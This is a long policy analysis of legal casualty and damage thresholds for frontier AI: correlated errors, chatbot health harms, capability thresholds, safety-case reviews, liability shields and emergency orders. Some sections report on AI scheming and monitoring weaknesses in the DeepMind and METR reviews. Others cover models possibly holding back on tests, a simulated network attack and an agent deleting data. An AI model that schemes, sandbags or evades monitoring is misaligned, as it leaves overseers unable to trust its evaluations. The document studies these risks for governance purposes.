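Some evidence suggests that dangerous errors cluster. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, after a radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could lead to serious harm. The models chose one of these dangerous answers 12% of the time on average. On the 15 worst questions the rate ranged from 53% to 97%, so at least a third of all the dangerous errors came from 7.5%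 of the questions. When the models also received short notes by clinicians, the average fell to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the notes, so no developer could expect to do as well, but one improvement in a model's sources can evidently remove many errors.

Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even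 when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because part of the agreement comes from the questions. Two students who have never met will often choose the same tempting wrong answer.

The same study also gives a nonfatal example. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate job applicants, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, but if one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may make the same mistake.

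Work from 2026 with newer models points the same way:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a calculation from how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, less often than the best single model, at 91%.
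- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three developers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3.

The medical evidence is weaker. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on 32 real cases that doctors had chosen as likely to mislead a model. All seven failed on 11 cases. But any two systems got the same verdict 74% of the time, not far above the 67% expected if they failed independently. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found little overlap between the cases on which different models did worst.

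When different companies' models make the same error, the total harm is larger, since a patient who checks one chatbot against another gets less protection than he thinks. But if every company's model gives the same wrong dose, the cause may lie in medical texts they all trained on, which makes it harder to blame any one developer's decision. The clustering of errors within each model is better evidence for counting deaths together.

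### Bad advice and actual injuries

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of some 200,000 conversations, 15,555 were about health. An AI judge rated about one in five of these as high-risk, for reasons such as unsafe doses or a failure to send the user to a doctor. When the judge could also see what some of the users had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations, it rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as risky for that user, as when a fitness plan ignored an old injury.

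The high-risk conversations made up about 1.7% of the collection, which would be 17 million out of a billion conversations a week. If one in 850,000 of those led to a death, there would be 20 deaths a week, as in the invented example. The volunteers don't represent all users and the judge may be wrong, but an assumed rate of one death per 50 million conversations is not absurdly high.

The estimate could also be far too high, because the study measured the risk of harm rather than actual harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a trial of an AI adviser in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where 7.8% of visits produced a harmful recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly followed the recommendation in 59% of those visits, or nearly 5% of all visits. A later review found no patients who had been harmed. That is reassuring about common injuries, but sixteen clinics are far too few to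 reveal a death rate of one in 850,000.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, which makes these groups about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These figures have a similar limitation, because they don't show how many of these people ChatGPT made better or worse. But the groups are so large that one change to how ChatGPT responds could affect many people. If an update led to serious harm for one in 10,000 of the suicidal users, it would harm 120 people every week.

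Individual deaths usually become public when a family sues. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy. ChatGPT helped her cut her medication from 400 milligrams towards zero, which doctors called unsafe, and she died of her epilepsy. Her parents are suing OpenAI. If other patients got similar advice, nobody outside the company could easily count them.

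### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a different reason to take small harms seriously in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Existential risks are risks of human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. On the usual *decisive* view, such a disaster would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an AI far more intelligent than people. On the *accumulative* view, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

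Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everybody, and automation has put huge numbers of people out of work. Society could manage any one of these problems, but together they make each other worse, and a shock that a healthier society would have survived becomes fatal.

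So accumulation here means that harms interact. The 1,040 deaths do not qualify just by being added together, because one patient's wrong dose does not make the next patient's more likely. They would qualify if, say, they destroyed people's trust in medicine just before a pandemic. A rule that counted deaths would also miss most of what worries Kasirzadeh, because propaganda and surveillance may kill nobody directly. Although the scenario is a thought experiment with no estimate of how likely such a collapse is, it undermines the assumption that a law on catastrophe can safely ignore every harm that starts small.

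### Popular products and good advice

The main reason to count the deaths together is that a developer can cause or prevent them together, since one update changes the answers everyone gets. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each major version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though it fell again with GPT-5.2 in two of them. The researchers can't fully separate the model's effect from that of the period in which people used it. But if the models caused these changes, a few decisions at one company altered the danger for hundreds of millions of people. Under a law that treats each death separately, no one would examine those decisions.

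But almost any mass-market product would pass the threshold. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, so a large carmaker's cars could easily be involved in more than 50 deaths without the company doing anything wrong. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* predicts that accidents such as bad health advice will increase with the number of users. A simple total would therefore identify the most popular model rather than the most dangerous one. Suppose a smaller rival has 10 million conversations a week and makes fatal errors four times as often per conversation. Its errors would kill about 42 people a year, which is below the threshold of 50.

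Legislators could avoid much of this by adding up only the deaths that come from the same correctable fault, and by considering the error rate as well as the total. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause, as Gomez and colleagues explain. For AI, a root cause is hard to define. The definition would have to be narrower than "the model is sometimes wrong about medicine" but broader than "the model misread this patient's question."

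Good advice also saves lives. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Following the AI's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In a related experiment with 101 doctors, those with access to AI wrote better treatment plans than those without.

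Both results come from questions that doctors wrote, but a patient at home may describe his symptoms badly. Without the model, he might have phoned a pharmacist rather than done nothing. Still, as with strict liability, a rule that drove a useful model off the market could cause more deaths than it prevented. The developer can usually fix a wrong dose without losing the good advice, so this risk doesn't justify leaving a known error uncorrected. The benefits should affect how a regulator responds to the deaths more than whether it counts them.

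Recalls and class actions already deal with repeated harm from cars and drugs, but both depend on somebody noticing the pattern first. A lawyer can't assemble a class of victims who don't know that a chatbot misled them, and no American agency clearly has the power to recall a general-purpose chatbot.

### How drug and car regulators find a pattern

In the United States, a drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients can send reports too. The FDA looks for problems that appear unusually often in reports about one drug. If 3% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, against 0.3% of the reports about other drugs, the drug deserves a closer look. The difference doesn't prove that the drug causes liver failure, so researchers may compare the medical records of people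 who took it with those of similar people who didn't. Depending on the result, the FDA can require a stronger warning, restrict the drug's use or seek its withdrawal.

Tracing harm to a product case by case works best for unusual injuries. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on a placebo. Heart attacks are so common that few doctors would have blamed a painkiller for any one of them.

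Carmakers regularly report deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose investigators look for parts that keep failing. A company that finds a safety defect must notify the owners and normally repair the cars for free. General Motors sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths, in crashes that each killed at most a few people. Some employees had known of the problem for about a decade before the main recall in 2014. The system can fail badly when a company doesn't report what it knows.

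Neither agency has to decide whether the deaths add up to a catastrophe. The car regulator can act on a defect that poses an unreasonable risk even if it hasn't killed anyone yet, and the drug regulator weighs a drug's dangers against its benefits. These standards address the objection about popular products better than any total could, because a car without a defect needs no repair, however many people buy it.

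Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, at Stanford, argue for similar reporting on frontier AI, because many of its risks appear only after release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that a general-purpose model can do harm in many forms and settings, which complicates reporting. An agency that knows about medicines, for example, may know nothing about deleted files.

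AI developers have one advantage over drug companies because they may hold records of the conversations. After one overdose, a developer could search for other users who got the same wrong dose, warn them and correct the model for everyone, perhaps within days. But it would have to read private medical conversations to find those users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who want safety checks to consider a user's history, warn that such checks could become surveillance.

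Gomez and colleagues propose another idea from finance for harms that never stop. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set limit. In the invented example, a regulator would treat 20 deaths a week as the baseline and step in after a week with 32, which chance alone would produce only about once every two years. This avoids a constant alarm, but the regulator would be accepting 1,040 deaths a year as normal, so the limit would have to fall as models improved.

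The method depends heavily on complete reporting. If only one death in ten were reported, the baseline would be two reports a week, and an update that raised deaths by 60% would increase the average to about three. But chance alone would produce three or more reports in about a third of weeks, so the regulator could easily miss the change.

### Figures that would settle the argument

Nobody has yet published the number of injuries from wrong answers per million conversations, which would be the most useful figure. A count of injuries alone can mislead. If reports rose from 120 to 180 in a year while conversations doubled, the rate of reported injuries would have fallen by 25%. To calculate this rate, a regulator would need conversation counts from developers and injury reports from hospitals and families.

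The reports would also have to identify the model's version and the error it made, so investigators could see how many injuries came from the same fault. To find out how many deaths good advice prevents, researchers would need to compare users with similar patients who asked a nurse, searched the web or did nothing. Developers could provide part of the evidence by giving an update to a randomly chosen half of their users first. If somebody follows up on the users' health, differences in injuries between the two halves are good evidence of what the update did.

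If a few repeatable faults caused most of the deaths, legislators could reasonably treat each fault as one event and count all its victims together. If the deaths came from thousands of unrelated mistakes, and patients who phoned a nurse fared no better, the total would mainly reflect how many people used the model.

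## Whether the risk of passing a threshold can be measured in advance

A developer can measure how often a model gives wrong answers, but catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Yet the state laws require developers to decide in advance whether a model poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

### Tests of ability in place of forecasts

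Developers mostly decide which abilities would make a model dangerous and test for those, rather than forecasting the harm itself. In practice, these *capability thresholds* stand in for the legal definition, because SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, specifies no number of deaths and is met if a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

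*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ so much that outsiders can hardly compare them. Google's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much expected harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic no longer had a cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic's published policy therefore didn't require it to restrict the model, though it could still choose to.

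A threshold's wording can also turn out to be flawed when a model reaches it. In April, Anthropic said that its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, read literally, covered "many models already". It said that this was not the risk it had meant and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated version. The new wording may well be better, but a threshold does little to restrain a company that can reword it after its models have arguably crossed it.

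### From a simulated attack to a dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues would tie these thresholds to expected harm, so that outsiders could compare them. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Estimate the yearly harm without AI. This is the number of attempts, times the chance that one succeeds, times the average loss from a success.
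3. Estimate how much harm AI would add through extra attempts or a higher success rate.
4. Link the success rate to a test score, so that the estimate changes when a better model appears.

In one scenario, criminals break into large companies' networks and demand a ransom. The researchers assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, and that half would succeed, at an average cost of 4 million dollars each. The yearly cost would be 100 billion dollars. They also assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts a year, and that 60% of these would succeed, as in the simulated attack. This would raise the yearly cost by 12 billion dollars.

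Ten such scenarios together add 67.9 billion dollars a year to a worldwide total of 500 billion. That total comes from an earlier study, which gave a 90% range of 100 billion to 1 trillion. All the other figures rise and fall with the total.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
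| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The range reflects only uncertainty about the worldwide total. It leaves out, for instance, uncertainty about the effect of vetting customers, which the researchers assumed and present as a target for auditors to check.

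The estimated cost of public access exceeds a billion dollars throughout the range. However, these estimates are yearly totals that include defence spending, while SB 53's billion-dollar threshold counts property damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Nearly three-quarters of their $67.9 billion figure comes from common crimes such as phishing and fraud.

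Their assumptions also allow a rough answer to the legal question. Only two of the ten scenarios have an average loss above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and an attack on a whole country's systems ($10 billion). AI would add 0.0024 and 0.00024 successful attacks a year in these scenarios, or together about one every 380 years. A third scenario, an attack through a software supplier, costs $500 million on average, and AI would add about one every three years. Some of those would presumably pass $1 billion, but the model contains only averages, so it can't be used to estimate how many. The model's evidence is weakest on the chance of a single huge incident, which is what the legal question is about.

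The total also depends little on the test score. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add 49.9 billion dollars a year, compared with 67.9 billion for one that succeeded 60% of the time. By this measure almost any capable model is dangerous, so the dollar figure is a poor way to tell models apart.

Even the success rate is uncertain. Multiplying experts' estimates for each phase of a similar attack gives 8.4%, compared with 60% in the simulation. Using the lower figure reduces the estimated harm from attacks on larger companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the harm from common crimes, the estimated total would fall to $30.7 billion.

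Anterola and colleagues therefore propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack at all, rather than basing the trigger on the dollar figure. They chose this trigger because no model had completed the attack before 2026. The computing budget would be fixed and the number of attempts chosen in advance. Anyone could check whether a model had met this rule, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate reliably. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and a model with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. To guard against a lucky run, the researchers would also require the lower end of the statistical range for the success rate to be above zero, but a single success always meets that requirement.

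### Why biology has no figure

The same researchers give no estimate of harm from biological attacks. Analysts can correct a bad guess about cybercrime using records of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three numbers would be guesses, with no outcomes to check them against.

Some stages of an attack mainly require information, while others require materials, equipment and practical skill, and the attacker has to succeed at every stage. If a novice has a 20% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of managing the practical work, the overall chance of success is 0.2%. A model that explained everything perfectly would raise it to 1%, but no further unless it also helped with the practical work. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because an attacker may have several routes through a practical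 stage, and laboratory automation is making some of the work easier.

Most tests cover the information stages. Anthropic came closest to testing the whole process in trials that compared the plans people wrote with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, Anthropic reported no margins of error, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. A legal duty that began at 2 would have excluded Opus 4.5 by a margin of 0.03, which could easily be chance.

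The companies also wrote their thresholds for much larger disasters than the law did. A model that could help someone kill 200 people, as in the pathogen release, might not trigger a safeguard designed for a pandemic, even though 200 deaths is four times the number in SB 53.

### Measuring speed when harm can't be estimated

Automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors, needs a different approach because it isn't an attack and has no particular victim. It could bring every other danger sooner, before defences are ready, and make loss of control more likely. It also has no precedent, so there is no earlier level of harm to use as a baseline.

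Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress, using an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Their trigger, derived from the three companies' own policies, is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 16.4 points a year. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend, so Mythos Preview did not meet the trigger.

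The threshold of five times the earlier trend in progress is the easiest to apply but the least informative about harm. Buying more computers could speed up progress as much as AI researchers could, and the earlier trend comes from only two models. The measure is also retrospective, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to progress made before it existed. The companies have already more or less accepted the level of five times the trend, and nobody has shown that four times would be safe.

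### What outside reviewers could confirm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months.

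The reviewers found that the case never defined "severe harm". Shah and colleagues had defined it elsewhere as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and had left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers thought the company still had to specify the scale of harm its argument covered, because nobody can check a safety claim without knowing which harms it rules out. They wrote their own definition, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and the British government's levels of severity. It covers a single incident that causes losses above a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

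Whether the argument works depends on how severe harm is defined. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everybody else. The reviewers responded with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in Britain alone. The outage passed a billion-dollar threshold without any stealth, but it hardly threatened humanity. It also resembles the deleted data. The reviewers concluded that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm without any scheming.

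METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did a similar review of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

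Agreement on these grounds doesn't last, because the next model may be capable enough. Anthropic's own risk rating had already worsened from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis. METR's review was also light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

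The company mostly expresses its risks in words. It calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and says its precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80% would calculate a 0.2% chance that the misalignment exists and the precautions fail. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 60% would calculate a 4% chance, which is twenty times higher.

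METR found automated research even harder to judge. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that danger. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

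### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers already estimate the cost of some unprecedented disasters. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress created a program in which insurers and the government share losses from terrorism. Every year the Treasury writes a detailed scenario and requires all but the smallest participating insurers to estimate what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes doing the same for AI (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

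In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, economic effects and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. In another exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants cost more than 240 billion dollars. The whole terrorism program costs the government only 4 to 7 million dollars a year.

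Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be larger and could trigger one another, which would make them harder to price. But they point out that a cyberattack or a biological weapon does much the same damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers' experience would still be useful. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told the Treasury that the terrorism insurance program was not designed for cyber risk and that most cyber incidents aren't terrorism. That is a good reason not to extend the insurance to AI, but it matters less for a yearly exercise in estimating losses.

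The greater limitation is that the insurers estimate the loss from a scenario they are given, but not how likely it is. If they put the loss at 20 billion dollars, the expected loss is 20 million a year when the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and 200,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. The exercise could therefore show that a disaster would pass the legal threshold, but not that its risk is foreseeable and material. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to set aside the least plausible catastrophes, but that discipline comes from selling policies, which requires insurers to consider the odds. An insurer filling in this survey can estimate the loss from an absurd scenario as carefully as from a realistic one.

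### Can such estimates carry legal duties?

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to pass the tests. This leads to the objection that a legislature shouldn't punish companies for misjudging a risk that experts can't measure.

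The usual reply is that regulators already act on modelled risk. Aviation rules set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for a manufacturer to test directly. American building codes aim to keep a typical building's risk of being destroyed by an earthquake to about 1% in 50 years. These estimates are better founded than any for AI, because engineers can test a valve thousands of times and geologists have long records of earthquakes, while a new frontier model may appear within months and attackers adapt to whatever stops them.

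Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because its regulators began with very poor risk estimates. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of parts and operators. A 1978 review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators, both of which the study had identified as major dangers. The study's probabilities were unreliable, but they would have helped regulators decide what to guard against.

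How precise a risk estimate must be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a model might cause 10 billion dollars of harm, and that either a test costing 5 million dollars or a delay costing 500 million would halve the risk. The test is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above 1 in 1,000, and the delay only if it is above 1 in 10. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, they differ by a factor of 25, but every expert should still support the test and reject the delay.

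The objection that this risk can't be measured in advance is strong against a law that would ban a model or fine its developer because of a calculated probability, but weak against duties to run tests, protect a model from theft and report what goes wrong. Those duties make up most of what the states now require. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own published promises, even if people disagree about the chance of a pandemic.

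Waiting for proof of a risk before imposing duties would also let developers avoid those duties by not testing. Some companies already act without proof. OpenAI, for example, applied its High safeguards for biology to GPT-5 although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Researchers could check at least one of the cyber model's predictions. It predicts that a public model like Mythos Preview would add 3,000 successful ransom attacks on large companies a year to the 25,000 assumed without AI, an increase of 12%. Insurance claims could show a change of that size if investigators recorded whether the attackers had used AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on the frequency and size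 of losses. To help assess the legal threshold, the database would need to record the size of each loss as well as the total, since an average can't show how many incidents pass a billion dollars.

How well a safeguard works is easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues calculate that vetted access would keep the added harm below a billion dollars a year only if it cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Auditors could test the vetting with false identities and stolen accounts and count how many got through.

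Research on biological risk most needs larger trials of the practical stages of an attack, using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. If 10% of novices succeed at a task without a model and 20% succeed with one, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A panel of experts could then estimate the chance of success at each stage separately, which would show whether they disagree about what models can do or about how hard the practical work is.

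Some of the evidence already exists, but only the developers have it. Publishing everything could help competitors or attackers, as Anthropic's redactions suggest, but a company could show the evidence in confidence to several independent reviewers and let them publish their conclusions. If their risk estimates still differed by a factor of twenty after seeing the same evidence, better disclosure alone would not settle the matter.

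## The threshold as a limit on lawsuits, federal orders and state law

A threshold of 50 or 100 casualties, or of a billion dollars, can protect a developer as well as burden it. Legislators have proposed nearly the same numbers to limit who can sue over a disaster, how the federal government can stop a model and what the states can require.

### The Illinois liability shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. The bill would shield developers that had published safety documents from liability for harm to at least 100 people or a billion dollars of property, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. It covers only harm that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled," either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did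 it.

OpenAI backed SB 3444 before changing its position, while Anthropic supported a competing bill. SB 3444 has not become law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which imposes duties on developers.

Suppose a careless developer's model helps somebody release a pathogen, and courts award $10 million for each death. The table shows what the developer would owe if it met the bill's conditions.

| Deaths | Under ordinary liability | Under SB 3444 |
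|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 60 | $600 million | $600 million |
| 99 | $990 million | $990 million |
| 100 | $1 billion | Nothing |
| 200 | $2 billion | Nothing |

The shield would give both sides in court strange incentives. A developer facing 99 claims would want to find a hundredth victim, and the families would want to show that one of the victims wasn't seriously injured. A family could have a good claim for weeks and lose it when the hundredth patient died. A business could sue over losses of 900 million dollars but would lose that right if they reached a billion.

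The shield would also weaken the incentive to prevent the larger disaster. If the chance of a release that kills 200 people is 1 in 1,000, a precaution that halves it saves the developer an expected $1 million under ordinary liability, so the developer would gladly spend $500,000 on it. Under the shield, the precaution would save the developer nothing in damages, as long as skipping it was careless rather than reckless.

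Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in testing and releases the model anyway might therefore lose the shield, while one that never ran the test might keep it. The bill limits this problem by requiring the developer to publish and follow a safety protocol, but the developer writes the protocol and chooses the tests.

### How easily a developer could qualify

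The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of things like the developer's tests, precautions and security, and the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. The protocol must also explain how the developer will monitor for critical harm after release, but the shield depends on the developer following the protocol "prior to the release". A developer that stopped monitoring a week after release could argue that it still qualified for the shield.

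A developer with a similar protocol would not need to write a new one. It could qualify by agreeing to the requirements in the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's similar law would also be enough. Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU code, and the large ones already have to comply with California's SB 53, so Illinois would have been offering immunity largely in return for things they were already doing.

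There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a developer that could owe any amount for a stranger's crime might withhold a useful model, and insurers might refuse to cover the developer. Congress accepted a similar argument for nuclear power. But the nuclear industry must contribute up to about $16 billion before its liability ends, whereas victims of a critical harm in Illinois would have received nothing from a developer that qualified for the shield.

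A cap on the developer's total liability would remove the oddest results of the threshold. If the cap were a billion dollars, 200 families could receive five million each, and the hundredth death would not eliminate the other 99 claims. The developer would have a financial reason to avoid the first billion dollars of damage, but would still have none to care whether a disaster cost two billion or two trillion.

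SB 3444 also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model's fatal errors kill 1,040 people in a year, treating the deaths as one catastrophe would normally bring the developer more duties, but under SB 3444 it could bring immunity. The developer would therefore argue for counting the deaths together, and the families would argue against it.

The families might also answer that their relatives chose to follow the advice, which could count as meaningful human intervention. The developer would reply that no human supervised the model when it wrote the answer, and that a person who gave out lethal doses so carelessly might be guilty of a crime. This reply has some basis because the bill includes crimes of negligence, and if a court accepted it, a law about catastrophe could block lawsuits over wrong answers.

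### Immunity for auditors

The July text of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give such a shield to the companies that check developers, but not to the developers themselves. It would require *very large frontier developers* to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a federally licensed auditor. A developer is in this group if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

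Nobody could sue a licensed auditor for carelessness if a catastrophic risk materialised in a model it had assessed. Lawsuits would be allowed only for death or serious physical injury caused by the auditor's "willful misconduct", and they would require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A business that lost two billion dollars in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor, even if the auditor had lied.

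This immunity is easier to defend than the Illinois shield because the victims could still sue the developer. An auditor with $20 million in assets could pay 200 bereaved families only $100,000 each, and few firms would take on the work if one missed flaw could ruin them. The government could also revoke the auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the auditor would lose only the business that the licence brings in, and regulators may hesitate to close one of a handful of auditors.

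The same auditor might not be immune after a smaller or different kind of accident. If it carelessly approved the safeguards on a coding agent that then deleted a company's data, the loss would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and ordinary law would decide whether the company could sue the auditor.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses California's casualty and damage thresholds. The procedure has several stages:

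1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
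4. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

A model could be out of use for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. If a company with 20 billion dollars of annual revenue depended entirely on one model, a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost it about 2.5 billion dollars in revenue. The Secretary could reduce that cost by restricting only certain users or uses, or by letting the model stay in service with better safeguards.

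Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models that the developer trained largely on the original model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by renaming or adjusting the model.

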